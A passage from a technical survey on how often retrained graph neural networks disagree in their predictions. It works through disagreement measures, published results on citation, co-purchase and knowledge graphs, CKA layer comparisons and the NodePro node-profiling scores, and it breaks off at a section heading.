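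In the ten-paper example, the own-words rule and the neighbour-majority rule each classify eight papers correctly and disagree on four, so $d = 0.4$. Both error rates are 0.2, so $d$ must lie between 0 and 0.4. It is at the upper limit, so normalised disagreement is 1. The neighbour-majority rule gives a different answer on two of the eight papers that the own-words rule gets right, so true disagreement is 2/8 = 0.25. It also differs on both papers that the own-words rule gets wrong, so false disagreement is 1. Swapping the two rules gives the same values.

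Every node belongs to one of the two groups. If $e$ is the error rate, the first model is right on a share $1 - e$ of the nodes and wrong on a share $e$, and adding up the disagreements in the two groups gives

$$d = (1-e)\,d_{\text{True}} + e\,d_{\text{False}}$$

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4.

The two measures also constrain each other. Over all pairs of runs it makes no difference which run comes first, so the nodes that only the first gets right are as common as the nodes that only the second gets right. The first group has the share $(1-e)\,d_{\text{True}}$. The second is part of the false disagreement, so its share is at most $e\,d_{\text{False}}$. It follows that

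$$d_{\text{False}} \ge \frac{1-e}{e}\,d_{\text{True}}$$

At 90% accuracy, false disagreement must be at least nine times true disagreement. A large gap between the two is therefore partly a result of arithmetic, and is weaker evidence than it seems that a model's errors change when it is retrained.

### Comparing probabilities

All the measures so far use only the predicted class, and a tiny change in probability can tip a node from one class to another. The mean absolute difference compares the full set of class probabilities instead:

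$$d_{\text{MAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,f_1,f_2}\left[\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big|f_1(x)_c - f_2(x)_c\big|\right]$$

$C$ is the number of classes and $f_1(x)_c$ is the probability that the first model assigns to class $c$. If there are two classes, one model might give a node probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 while the other gives it 0.49 and 0.51. The models then predict different classes, but their mean absolute difference is only 0.02. In the earlier case of 0.51 against 0.99, where the models predict the same class, the difference is 0.48.

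This measure is hard to compare between datasets because the sum can never exceed 2 and the formula divides it by $C$. The largest possible value is 1 with two classes and 0.2 with ten.

None of these measures can detect decision-basis multiplicity. *Distilling Influences to Mitigate Prediction Churn in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) adds one that compares the evidence behind two models' predictions. For a given node, it lists how strongly each surrounding node influences each model's prediction, then measures how much the two lists differ.

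### Fifty runs on seven graphs

In 2022, Klabunde and Lemmerich were the first to systematically measure disagreement among GNNs that classify nodes. Two earlier studies had looked at how randomness affects node embeddings, which are representations learned without labels.

The experiment used seven graphs: the citation networks CiteSeer and Pubmed, the co-authorship networks CS and Physics, the Amazon co-purchase networks Computers and Photo, and WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles. On each graph, 50 GCNs and 50 GATs were trained, all with two layers. Within each set of 50, the labelled nodes, settings and other sources of randomness were fixed, so the models differed only in their initial weights and any rounding differences the GPU introduced. This isolates the effect of initialisation, but a model retrained on new labels might change more.

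The table gives seven of the 14 results from Klabunde and Lemmerich, all in percent.

| Graph and model | Accuracy | Disagreement | Normalised | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer, GAT | 69.0 | 10.3 | 15.3 | 5.1 | 21.8 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 69.1 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 76.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| WikiCS, GCN | 79.4 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| Computers, GCN | 81.0 | 10.5 | 24.9 | 5.1 | 33.3 |
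| Physics, GAT | 91.9 | 3.8 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 25.9 |
| Physics, GCN | 92.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 12.3 |

Disagreement was between 1.6% and 4% on five of the graphs and between 7% and 11% on CiteSeer and Computers. More accurate models tended to disagree less, with clear exceptions. GCNs were more accurate on Computers than on Pubmed but disagreed four times as often on Computers. On CiteSeer, GAT and GCN had nearly the same accuracy, yet two GATs disagreed on 10.3% of papers and two GCNs on 7.3%.

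Some disagreement is unavoidable because the runs were not exactly equal in accuracy. For GAT on CiteSeer, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.88 percentage points. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, two runs differ by about one point on average, so they must disagree on at least about 1% of papers. They disagreed on 10.3%, about ten times that minimum. The upper limit on disagreement is about 62%, so the normalised value in the table is (10.3 − 1)/(62 − 1), or about 0.15.

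Klabunde and Lemmerich remark that the predicted probabilities differed little between runs. The mean absolute difference for GCN on Computers was only 2.4%, but this is an average over ten categories, so the total change per product was 24%. Half of that, about 12%, is the probability that moved between categories, because each shift is counted once where probability falls and again where it rises. This is slightly more than the 10.5% of products whose predicted category changed, so the probabilities were no more stable than the predicted categories, at least on this graph.

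### How many errors two runs share

The formula that links the measures can be used to check the published numbers. For GAT on CiteSeer, it gives 0.6904 × 5.11 + 0.3096 × 21.83 = 3.53 + 6.76 = 10.29%, compared with the reported 10.31%. A small gap is expected because the reported values are averages over many pairs, and an average of products is not exactly the product of the averages.

The two terms also show where the disagreement lies. Papers that the first run misclassifies make up 31% of the test set but account for about two thirds of the disagreement. Since the papers that only one run gets right divide equally between the two runs, one can work out what a typical pair does with every paper:

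| Outcome for a pair of GATs on CiteSeer | Share of test papers |
|---|---|
| Both right | 65.5% |
| Exactly one right | 7.1% |
| Both wrong, with different topics | 3.2% |
| Both wrong, with the same topic | 24.2% |

When one run misclassifies a paper, another run assigns it the same wrong topic 78% of the time and the correct topic 11% of the time.

If the runs made their errors independently, exactly one of them would be right on a share $2e(1-e)$ of the papers, which is 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or about 43%. Total disagreement would be higher, because the two runs would predict different wrong topics for some papers. The observed disagreement of 10.3% is less than a quarter of 43%, so the runs share most of their errors. The same calculation gives at least 31% for GCN on Computers, where the observed value was 10.5%, and at least 14% for GCN on Physics, where it was 1.6%.

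Shared errors are unsurprising because all 50 runs learned from the same labels, and Ness and colleagues' results suggested that the same node can have both misleading features and misleading neighbours. Some labels may also be incorrect. The measures do not separate these causes.

Klabunde and Lemmerich's figure of up to a third of misclassified nodes comes from GCN on Computers, where the false disagreement is 33.3%. It counts every misclassified product that gets a different category in the second run, even if the new category is also wrong. By the same arithmetic as for CiteSeer, the second run corrected about 22% of the first run's errors and replaced about 12% with a different error.

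On Physics, where accuracy is high, GCN's true disagreement of 0.79% arithmetically implies a false disagreement of at least 10%, and the observed value was 12.3%. Nearly all of the gap between the two measures therefore arises because errors are rare. On CiteSeer, the corresponding minimum for GAT was about 11%, but the observed value was 21.8%, so different runs often predicted different wrong topics for the same paper.

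The same 2022 study also examined which nodes change class most often and how model size and training settings affect disagreement.

### The same seed on different hardware

To see how much of the disagreement came from the hardware, Klabunde and Lemmerich repeated training with the same data and random seed. GCN gave identical results every time, but GAT still varied, sometimes considerably. They attribute this to their software library, PyTorch Geometric, which does not fix the order of additions on the GPU. GAT also varied slightly when they trained it on a CPU, which they had not expected.

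Overall, the GPU caused much smaller differences than new initial weights did. Fixing the seed therefore removes most of the variation on a given machine, but it doesn't make the predictions more trustworthy, because it shows only one of the 50 runs.

More recent evidence from link prediction suggests that hardware can matter more. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained knowledge graph completion models on five types of Nvidia GPU, keeping every seed fixed. The predictions varied about as much as they did when the seeds changed. This is compatible with the earlier result, because repeating a run on one machine is a milder test than moving it to another type of GPU. The tasks and training procedures also differed, so the comparison does not show how much a GCN's node classifications would vary across the five GPUs.

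### Larger graphs and whole-graph tasks

The 2022 models were small by current standards. They had two layers, were trained on the whole graph at once, and lacked the normalisation and shortcut connections that help deeper GNNs train. No newer study seems to have repeated the full set of measurements for node classification on graphs with millions of nodes, or with graph transformers, which let distant nodes exchange information directly.

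Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained ten runs each of GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and P-GNN for a benchmark called ReSi. The trained models are public and could be used for a partial update. Two of the three graphs, Flickr and ogbn-arxiv, are much larger than CiteSeer. The study tested whether 24 measures of similarity between two models' internal representations could predict how similar the models' predictions are. The results show that comparing representations can't replace comparing predictions. For GraphSAGE on Flickr, the best measure had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the difference in predicted probabilities, and several had a correlation near zero.

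Some evidence also comes from models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained a graph isomorphism network (GIN) on BACE, a set of molecules labelled by whether they block a certain enzyme. A GIN is a GNN that adds up the neighbours' representations. Its average accuracy was 74.2%, and two runs disagreed on 23.0% of the test molecules. An MLP that worked from a fixed list of chemical substructures had 77.9% accuracy and 16.1% disagreement.

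These figures measure something broader than those from 2022, because the disagreement reflects the choice of training data as well as the initial weights. Prastalo and Jablonka drew each run's training sample at random with replacement from the same pool of molecules, so two samples had only about 40% of the pool in common. For the MLP, the data seem to matter more than the initial weights. Averaging five networks with different initial weights but the same training sample lowered disagreement on BACE by only 0.3 points. If initial weights had caused most of the disagreement, averaging should have lowered it much more. This check used the MLP, so it does not show how much of the GIN's 23% comes from each cause.

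With only two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right. The GIN runs disagree on 23.0% of molecules, and in half of these cases, or 11.5% of molecules, the first run is wrong and the second is right. The first run's error rate is 25.8%, so the second run corrects about 45% of its errors, compared with 11% for GAT on CiteSeer. Independent errors would produce 38% disagreement, so the GIN runs were much closer to independence than the citation models. Part of this difference must come from the different training samples, and one small dataset with 242 test molecules is weak evidence about whole-graph tasks in general.

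Retrained models can also differ in accuracy on whole-graph tasks. *Multi-RF Fusion with Multi-GNN Blending for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports ten runs of one GIN setup on ogbg-molhiv, a benchmark where the model predicts whether a molecule inhibits HIV. The runs differed only in their random seed, but their AUC ranged from 0.743 to 0.780. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one. If two runs from the ends of that range disagree, part of the reason is that one is better. A study of multiplicity on this benchmark would first have to select runs with similar scores.

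*SiGMA* (2025) examined how hard individual graphs are for independently trained models. It found some graphs that nearly every run predicted correctly and others that remained difficult across runs. This pattern was broadly the same for GCN, GIN, GAT and GraphGPS, which combines message passing with transformer attention. The result fits the finding that CiteSeer models share most of their errors, and extends it to a design with transformer components. But when models get a graph right half the time, the success rate does not show whether they are all unsure about it or split into two confident groups.

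### Link prediction on knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (France, has capital, Paris), in which a labelled edge joins two nodes called entities. Link prediction fills in the missing part of a triple, such as (France, has capital, ?). The model scores every entity as a possible answer and ranks them. The usual measure of quality is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. If the correct entity comes first for one question and fourth for another, the MRR is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

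MRR depends only on the correct answer's rank, so two runs can have the same MRR but put different entities in the remaining places. Méroué and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary runs that predict diseases the drug ribavirin could treat. The top two predictions are hepatitis and bronchitis in one run, asthma and bronchitis in another, and anaemia and botulism in the third. A laboratory that tested these predictions would do different experiments depending on the seed.

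To measure this, they compute the share of entities that the top-ten lists from two runs have in common. If we treat every entity as a class, the same measure with only the top entity equals one minus the disagreement $d$.

They trained seven kinds of model with five seeds each on three standard knowledge graphs. Only one of the seven is a GNN, the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), which has separate weights for each type of relation. The others learn a vector for every entity and score triples with a geometric rule, a product of vectors or another type of neural network. The R-GCN needed too much memory for FB15k-237, so there are GNN results for only the other two graphs.

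For most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave the same top answer to at most about 60% of the questions. This is far more disagreement than in node classification, but this task also has many more possible answers. CiteSeer has six topics, while FB15k-237 has 14,541 entities, so when two runs both miss the correct answer, there are thousands of wrong ones they could give.

RotatE, which represents each relation as a rotation, is the clearest case of equal scores with different answers. On FB15k-237, its MRR was 0.288 with a standard deviation of only 0.001, but two runs shared on average 4.3 of their top ten entities. For nearly a quarter of the questions, no entity appeared in the top ten of all five runs. On another graph, WN18RR, the overlap was lower, at 2.3 out of ten, but the MRR also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.039 around 0.326, so some of the disagreement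 may come from runs of unequal quality.

TransE, which represents each relation as a shift from one point to another, was more stable. Two runs agreed on the top answer at least 80% of the time and shared nearly eight of the top ten. The type of model made more difference than the source of randomness. For every model, including the R-GCN, changing only the initial weights, the order of the training triples, the dropout or the false triples used as negative examples caused about as much variation as changing all four together. In Apicella and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, by contrast, initial weights stood out from the other sources.

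Better models were not reliably more stable either. For each type of model, Méroué and colleagues compared the settings with the best, median and worst MRR. The worst settings were usually the least stable, but the best and median settings showed no consistent difference in stability. In the 2022 results for node classification, by contrast, more accurate models mostly had lower disagreement.

In a second paper, *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) asked how well a model's runs could perform in combination. They trained each model 20 times and, for every question, took the best rank that any run gave to the correct answer. They call this imaginary combination an oracle because choosing the best run requires knowing the answer. Most of the models are again not GNNs, the exception being NBFNet, which uses message passing to search for paths between entities.

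The oracle did substantially better than individual runs, even when all the runs came from the same model. In an illustration from the paper, two runs that each have an MRR of 0.40 reach 0.70 together because they succeed on different questions. The gains soon levelled off as the number of runs grew, and there were some questions that no run of any model got right. Link prediction therefore also has some errors common to all runs, despite the large disagreement between them.

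The oracle's score is an upper limit, and part of its lead over single runs may be luck. If 20 runs each guessed at random between two candidates, at least one would almost certainly be right, and the oracle would get full credit for a question that no run had learned to answer.

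## Which nodes change class, and which training choices matter

In 2022, Klabunde and Lemmerich studied which nodes change class and whether a different training procedure would change fewer of them, which an overall disagreement of 10% does not show. They used the same kind of GCNs and GATs that gave the figures above.

### Position in the graph

They described each node's position with three standard measures. PageRank measures how central a node is, as the share of time a reader would spend there if they followed edges at random and occasionally jumped to a random node. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are connected by an edge. A node with four neighbours has six such pairs, so if three of them are connected, its coefficient is 0.5. The k-core of a graph is what remains after repeatedly deleting every node with fewer than $k$ neighbours, and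 a node's core number is the largest $k$ for which the node is in the k-core. In a triangle with one extra node attached to a corner, the three corners have a core number of 2 and the extra node has a core number of 1.

For each measure, Klabunde and Lemmerich sorted the nodes into seven groups of equal size and computed the disagreement within each group. Disagreement fell as PageRank rose on every graph except Pubmed, though the size of the drop varied widely between graphs. On all seven graphs, disagreement was highest in the group with the lowest core numbers and lowest in the group with the highest core numbers, with no clear trend in between.

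Clustering had a less consistent effect. Nodes with low clustering coefficients tended to change class more often. As the coefficient increased, disagreement kept falling on WikiCS and CS, fell and then rose on Physics and Computers, and had no clear trend on Photo. On CiteSeer and Pubmed, more than 65% of the nodes have a coefficient of zero, so the nodes could not be divided into groups of equal size.

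Disagreement also differed widely between classes, but small classes were no less stable than large ones.

### Why accuracy accounts for most of the pattern

Most of these differences follow from differences in accuracy. False disagreement, the chance that a second run changes a wrong answer, was often about the same in every group, and so was normalised disagreement. Since $d = (1-e)\,d_{\text{True}} + e\,d_{\text{False}}$ and the first term cannot exceed the second, within any group of nodes

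$$e\,d_{\text{False}} \le d \le 2e\,d_{\text{False}}$$

If false disagreement is 20% everywhere, peripheral nodes with a 30% error rate must have a disagreement between 6% and 12%, and central nodes with a 10% error rate must have a disagreement between 2% and 4%. Central nodes change class less often mainly because fewer of them are misclassified, since a central node that one run misclassifies is about as likely to change class as a misclassified peripheral node.

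This does not explain why central nodes are easier to classify. They may be easier because a GNN combines information from more neighbours for them, so a single misleading neighbour has less influence.

### Training choices, one at a time

To study the training procedure, Klabunde and Lemmerich changed one setting and kept the others fixed.

The largest experiment varied the share of nodes with training labels from 1% to 60%. It used 42,000 models, one for each combination of six label shares, ten data splits, seven graphs, two designs and 50 initialisations. Disagreement and the error rate both fell as the number of labels grew, except on Pubmed, where disagreement did not fall. The other measures of disagreement followed the same trend, so extra labels apparently made the remaining errors more consistent between runs as well as reducing their number.

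The optimiser is the version of gradient descent used in training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can be extended with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Adam also adapts the step size for each weight. Plain SGD had much higher disagreement and more errors than the other two, but it may not have finished training, because the standard procedure's learning rate and stopping rule were chosen for Adam. No optimiser was best for both designs. For GCNs, SGD with momentum had disagreement as low as Adam's or lower, again except on Pubmed. For GATs, Adam was slightly better. Disagreement mostly rose and fell with the error rate across optimisers.

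L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of the squared weights times a chosen strength to the loss, lowered disagreement only slightly at moderate strengths. Compared with no regularisation, the strongest setting lowered every measure of disagreement on five of the seven graphs, and disagreement fell even where the error rate hardly changed. This makes sense if several solutions fit the labels equally well, because the penalty gives the solution with smaller weights a lower total loss.

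High dropout rates, by contrast, slightly increased disagreement for GCNs on six of the seven graphs, whether or not the error rate rose. A carefully tuned rate sometimes lowered both disagreement and error. High dropout may increase disagreement because a unit in the same position can develop a different function in each run, so switching it off has different effects. Differences in which units were switched off are unlikely to be the cause, because the runs differed only in their initial weights.

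Wider networks disagreed less, in tests of widths from 8 to 256 hidden units per layer. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit in medical models, but attributes it to the higher accuracy of larger models. Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation for GNNs, because disagreement fell even for models whose error rate did not.

Disagreement and errors both increased as the number of layers rose from two to six. On Physics, disagreement nearly quadrupled even though accuracy fell little. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of depth, because each extra layer also added dropout, which tends to raise disagreement by itself.

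### Combining the settings

Klabunde and Lemmerich then combined the settings that had given the lowest disagreement: a width of 256, two layers, a dropout rate of 0.2, an L2 strength of 0.0001, and SGD with a momentum of 0.9. Because of memory limits, GAT on Physics had a width of 200. The combined setup had lower disagreement than the standard setup on six of the seven graphs for GCN and on five for GAT, but it did not always have a lower error rate.

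The test probably makes the combined setup look better than it is, since Klabunde and Lemmerich chose the settings on the same graphs and data. They caution that their experiments show statistical relationships and do not establish how accuracy, settings and stability affect one another. For example, the combined setup might be more stable partly because its runs vary less in accuracy. They offer the settings as rough guidance for choosing between models that perform equally well. They found no single property of Pubmed that explains why its results so often differed from those on the other datasets.

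### Deeper networks with normalisation and skip connections

The 2022 models had neither normalisation nor residual connections. Normalisation rescales the values inside a network to keep them in a similar range from layer to layer. A residual, or skip, connection carries a layer's input past the layer and combines it with the output. Klabunde and Lemmerich suggested that their deeper models made more errors because they lacked such techniques.

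*The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It attributes most of the failure of deep GNNs to their weights and activation functions, which can cause the same problem in any deep network. Researchers usually blame oversmoothing, meaning that repeated mixing with neighbours makes all nodes' representations alike. Park and colleagues removed one step at a time from 128-layer GCNs and GATs. Without mixing between neighbours, the representations still shrank towards zero about as fast as in the full model. With mixing alone, they became alike much more slowly. With both skip connections and batch normalisation, GCNs trained successfully with up to 1,024 layers.

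One technique alone may not be enough. *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* (2026) lists earlier results in which 64-layer networks reached 27.9% accuracy on Cora with residual connections and 35.3% with batch normalisation. Normalisation can even reduce accuracy when labels are scarce. In *When Design Rules Break* (2026), adding it to a GIN lowered accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer to between 11% and 48%, because their 140 and 120 training nodes were too few for stable averages.

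All of these results concern accuracy. Better training might remove the extra errors of deep GNNs without removing the extra disagreement. Klabunde and Lemmerich cite a 2021 study of image networks, in which Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues found that batch normalisation made accuracy vary less between runs but made predictions disagree more. No newer study seems to have repeated the 2022 tests on GNNs with normalisation and residual connections, changing one setting at a time.

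The closest study is *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles*, in which Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned GNNs in a framework that includes both techniques and tested them on 14 graphs. They measured error inconsistency, the share of nodes that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. It is never higher than disagreement, because it leaves out nodes to which the two models assign different wrong classes. The table gives their results for pairs of runs with different seeds, beside the accuracy of a tuned GCN.

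| Graph | GCN accuracy (%) | Error inconsistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Genius, a social network | 92.32 | 2.25 |
| Snap-Patents, citations between patents | 54.96 | 11.99 |
| Arxiv-year, citations between papers | 54.29 | 13.07 |
| Squirrel-filter, links between Wikipedia pages | 44.79 | 15.85 |

Runs of these newer networks still differ, and they differ more on graphs where accuracy is lower, as was also found in 2022. The runs share most of their errors, though. If their errors were independent, error inconsistency would be about 14% on Genius and 49% on Squirrel-filter.

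Deng and colleagues also changed one setting of a tuned model and compared the result with the original. On Amazon-Ratings, a co-purchase network, moving the dropout rate from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75 nearly doubled the error inconsistency. Changing the type of skip connection had a smaller effect, which varied by graph. These comparisons show how much a new setting changes the predictions, but not whether it makes runs that share it agree more or less with each other, which was the question studied in 2022. *Rethinking Multi-Label Node Classification* (2026) recommends tuning depth together with normalisation, dropout and residual connections, so testing one setting at a time could also miss how they interact.

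Changing the training data had the largest effect. On Squirrel-filter, two GCNs trained on different random halves of the labelled nodes had an error inconsistency of 21.38%, compared with 15.85% for different seeds. Training on half the labels lowered each model's accuracy by only about one point.

### Comparing representations layer by layer

To find where in the network runs start to differ, Klabunde and Lemmerich compared each layer with the same layer of another run, using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' representations, with one row per node and one column per hidden unit, and shift each column so that its average is zero. Then, in the form given by *Train Small, Deploy Large* (2026),

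$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\ \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of representations have the same geometry, and 0 means that they share no linear structure.

With four nodes and one hidden unit per model, CKA is 1 if the first model's values are (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second's are (2, 2, −2, −2). If the second model's values are instead (1, −1, 1, −1), CKA is 0, and if they are (1, 1, 1, −3), CKA is 16/(4 × 12), or 1/3.

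CKA in effect compares the similarity of each pair of nodes in one model with the similarity of the same pair in the other. According to *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), CKA doesn't change if you reorder the hidden units, rotate the representations or scale them all by the same factor. A trained GCN and a copy with its hidden units shuffled therefore have a CKA of 1, even though the straight line between their weights may cross a loss barrier.

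In the 2022 experiments, layers closer to the output were usually less alike across runs, and their similarity varied more. Layers of deeper networks were less alike than those of shallow ones. There were a few exceptions, such as GCNs on WikiCS and Computers. The first layers were extremely similar despite their random initial weights. This puzzled Klabunde and Lemmerich, because it means the later layers diverged after receiving nearly the same input.

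CKA itself may be part of the answer. Multiplying node features by a matrix of independent random weights roughly preserves how similar the nodes are to one another, and wider layers preserve this more closely. The first layers of two networks can therefore have a high CKA before any training. This argument ignores the activation function and the changes made by training.

More recent results only partly agree. In *Enhancing Graph Neural Networks*, Agbaje, Mitra and colleagues (2025) trained three-layer networks on CiteSeer and computed CKA from pooled representations.

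| Pair of networks with different initial weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GCNs | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Two GraphSAGE models | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| GCN and GAT | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| GCN and GraphSAGE | 0.22 | 0.076 | 0.046 |

The GraphSAGE models became less alike with depth, but the GCNs were least alike in the middle. Each row has only one pair, so these differences could be due to chance.

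*On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (2025) compared five pairs of networks for each design. A graph metanetwork is a GNN whose input is another neural network, treated as a graph. CKA stayed between 0.9 and 1 at every layer for pairs of ordinary MLPs or image networks, but for pairs of metanetworks it was clearly lower at the third layer and did not rise during training.

### What CKA can miss

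Large patterns in the representations dominate CKA. Suppose two models share one pattern of size 3 across the nodes, and each also has a pattern of size 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other. Their CKA is $3^4/(3^4+1^4)$, or about 0.99. If the small patterns decide the class of some nodes, the models can disagree on those nodes even though their representations look almost identical. CKA of the hidden layers also does not measure differences in the layer that turns representations into classes. When Ness and colleagues retrained only that layer, the predictions changed even though every earlier representation stayed the same and so had a CKA of exactly 1 with the original.

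CKA can also be a poor guide to how nodes form groups. In *RTD-Lite*, Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025) split a cloud of 300 points into 2 to 12 clusters and compared each version with the original. As the number of clusters grew, CKA changed erratically, while their own measure, which compares how points join into clusters at different distances, changed steadily. They also applied their measure to four kinds of GNN trained on Amazon Computers from different seeds. Each layer was closer to the same layer in another run than to any other layer, so the runs kept a common order of processing even where their representations differed.

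Another measure ranks the stability of designs differently. In *Geometric Instability of Graph Neural Networks on Large Graphs*, Morris, Shen and colleagues (2023) computed the average similarity between connected nodes' representations in each of 30 runs, then took the standard deviation across runs. On Cora it was 1.7% for GAT, 3.0% for GraphSAGE, 4.0% for GCN and 6.7% for GIN, and the order was the same on the much larger ogbn-arxiv. Yet in the 2022 experiments, GATs had less stable predictions than GCNs on six of seven graphs. The results may differ because the two studies used different graphs, or because an average over all edges can stay constant while individual nodes' representations change.

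Klabunde and colleagues compared 24 measures in the ReSi benchmark. CKA ranked first for language models but only 11th for GNNs, where measures that compare each node's nearest neighbours in the representation tended to do better. For GraphSAGE on Flickr, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.58 with differences in predicted probabilities and a statistically insignificant 0.27 with differences in accuracy.

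CKA did better at detecting when models relied on different evidence. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial features that revealed the correct label with varying reliability, and trained a group of models at each level of reliability. For GraphSAGE on Flickr, CKA separated the groups perfectly. But the planted features probably created a strong difference, and the test used only the last hidden layer. CKA may not detect subtler differences in which words or neighbours two ordinary runs use.

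## Profiling nodes to see where equally accurate models differ

A disagreement rate measures how often two models differ, but not what the nodes they differ on have in common or how each model learned to classify them. Zhao and colleagues study both questions with NodePro, which gives every node a profile of five scores. Three measure how unusual the node is in the data, and two measure how one model's prediction for it developed during training.

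### Three scores from the data

Intra-class feature dissimilarity compares a node's features with those of the other nodes in its class:

$$S_f(v) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V_c|-1}\sum_{u \in V_c,\ u \neq v} \frac{x_v \cdot x_u}{\lVert x_v\rVert\,\lVert x_u\rVert}$$

$V_c$ is the set of nodes in $v$'s class, and the fraction inside the sum is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors. If two Cora papers each contain 20 words from the vocabulary and share five of them, their similarity is 5/20, or 0.25. A paper that overlapped this much with every other paper on its topic would score 0.75. A high score means that the paper's words are unusual for its topic, which should make it harder to classify for a model that relies on words.

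Neighbourhood class divergence compares the labels around a node with the labels that usually surround its class:

$$S_l(v) = \sum_{c} P_v(c)\,\ln\frac{P_v(c)}{Q(c)}$$

$P_v(c)$ is the share of $v$'s neighbours that belong to class $c$, and $Q(c)$ is the average share for nodes of $v$'s own class. In practice, a tiny constant prevents the logarithm of zero. Suppose papers on one topic have an average of 80% of their neighbours on the same topic and 20% on one other. A paper whose neighbours all belong to the other topic scores ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. A paper with an even mix scores 0.22, but so does a paper whose neighbours all share its topic, since ln(1/0.8) is also 0.22. The score measures how far a node is from its class average, so it can be high for nodes that are easier than average as well as for harder ones.

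Random-walk class divergence covers a wider area around the node. It is the share of visits, across several random walks from the node, that land on nodes of a different class. If ten walks of five steps make 50 visits and 15 of those are to nodes of a different class, the score is 0.3.

A node can have a low value on one of the last two scores and a high value on the other. If the members of one class almost always link to another class, their neighbourhood divergence is close to zero, because such neighbours are typical for them, but their random-walk divergence may be high. Zhao and colleagues took the idea for the neighbourhood score from earlier work, which found that GNNs can separate classes without homophily as long as the nodes of each class have similar surroundings.

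### Two scores from training

For the other two scores, Zhao and colleagues took 80 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights, at even intervals during one run. Let $p_e$ be the probability that the model assigns to the node's true class at checkpoint $e$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all $E$ checkpoints. The scores are

$$v_{ep} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e (p_e - \bar p)^2, \qquad v_{al} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e p_e(1-p_e)$$

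The first measure is the variance of the probability during training. The second is largest when the probability stays near 0.5 and small when it stays near 0 or 1. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) introduced both for tabular data such as patient records, calling the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty.

Here are two nodes with the same average probability, each with four checkpoints:

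| Probability of the true class | $\bar p$ | $v_{ep}$ | $v_{al}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The sums match for a general reason. Write $\overline{p^2}$ for the average of the squared probabilities. Then $v_{ep} = \overline{p^2} - \bar p^2$ and $v_{al} = \bar p - \overline{p^2}$, and adding them gives

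$$v_{ep} + v_{al} = \bar p\,(1 - \bar p)$$

Seedat and colleagues derive the same result from the law of total variance. It means that once we know a node's average probability, either score determines the other, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence. Among nodes with the same average, those whose probability fluctuates more always have a lower $v_{al}$.

Seedat and colleagues prefer $v_{al}$ for sorting examples because variance alone can miss uncertain predictions. If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.5 at every checkpoint, the variance is zero, but $v_{al}$ is 0.25, its maximum.

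The name "epistemic uncertainty" can be misleading here because it usually refers to uncertainty that more data could remove, but the probability also changes over the checkpoints of one run because the model is learning. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for Cora's seven topics, keeps the true topic at 1/7 for the first quarter of training, and then holds it at 0.95 for the rest. The true topic's average probability is about 0.748. A model that reached 0.95 sooner and stayed there would have a higher average, so the profile partly measures how fast the model learns.

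### Easy, hard and ambiguous nodes

NodePro sorts nodes into three categories using $\bar p$ and $v_{al}$:

- A node is easy if $\bar p \ge 0.75$ and $v_{al}$ is below the median for all nodes.
- A node is hard if $\bar p \le 0.25$ and $v_{al}$ is below the median.
- Every other node is ambiguous.

The word "ambiguous" here is unrelated to ambiguity as a measure of predictive multiplicity, since the categories describe a single model.

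With a median of 0.15, the first node in the table would be easy and the second ambiguous, even though the second node's probability never changed. The rule can therefore classify a node as easy because confidence temporarily dropped.

In a seminar talk, *Instance-level Node Profiling For Graph-structured Data*, Zhao (2026) described easy nodes as consistently right and hard nodes as consistently wrong. This description doesn't exactly match the rule, which uses probabilities instead of predicted classes. With seven topics, a model that gives a paper's true topic a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.1 classifies the paper correctly, but if these probabilities never change, the paper can never count as easy. If the true topic gets 0.24 and each of the others about 0.13, the prediction is still correct, but $\bar p$ is low enough for the hard category. The paper then counts as hard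 if its $v_{al}$ of 0.18 is below the median.

### GAT and GraphSAGE on Cora

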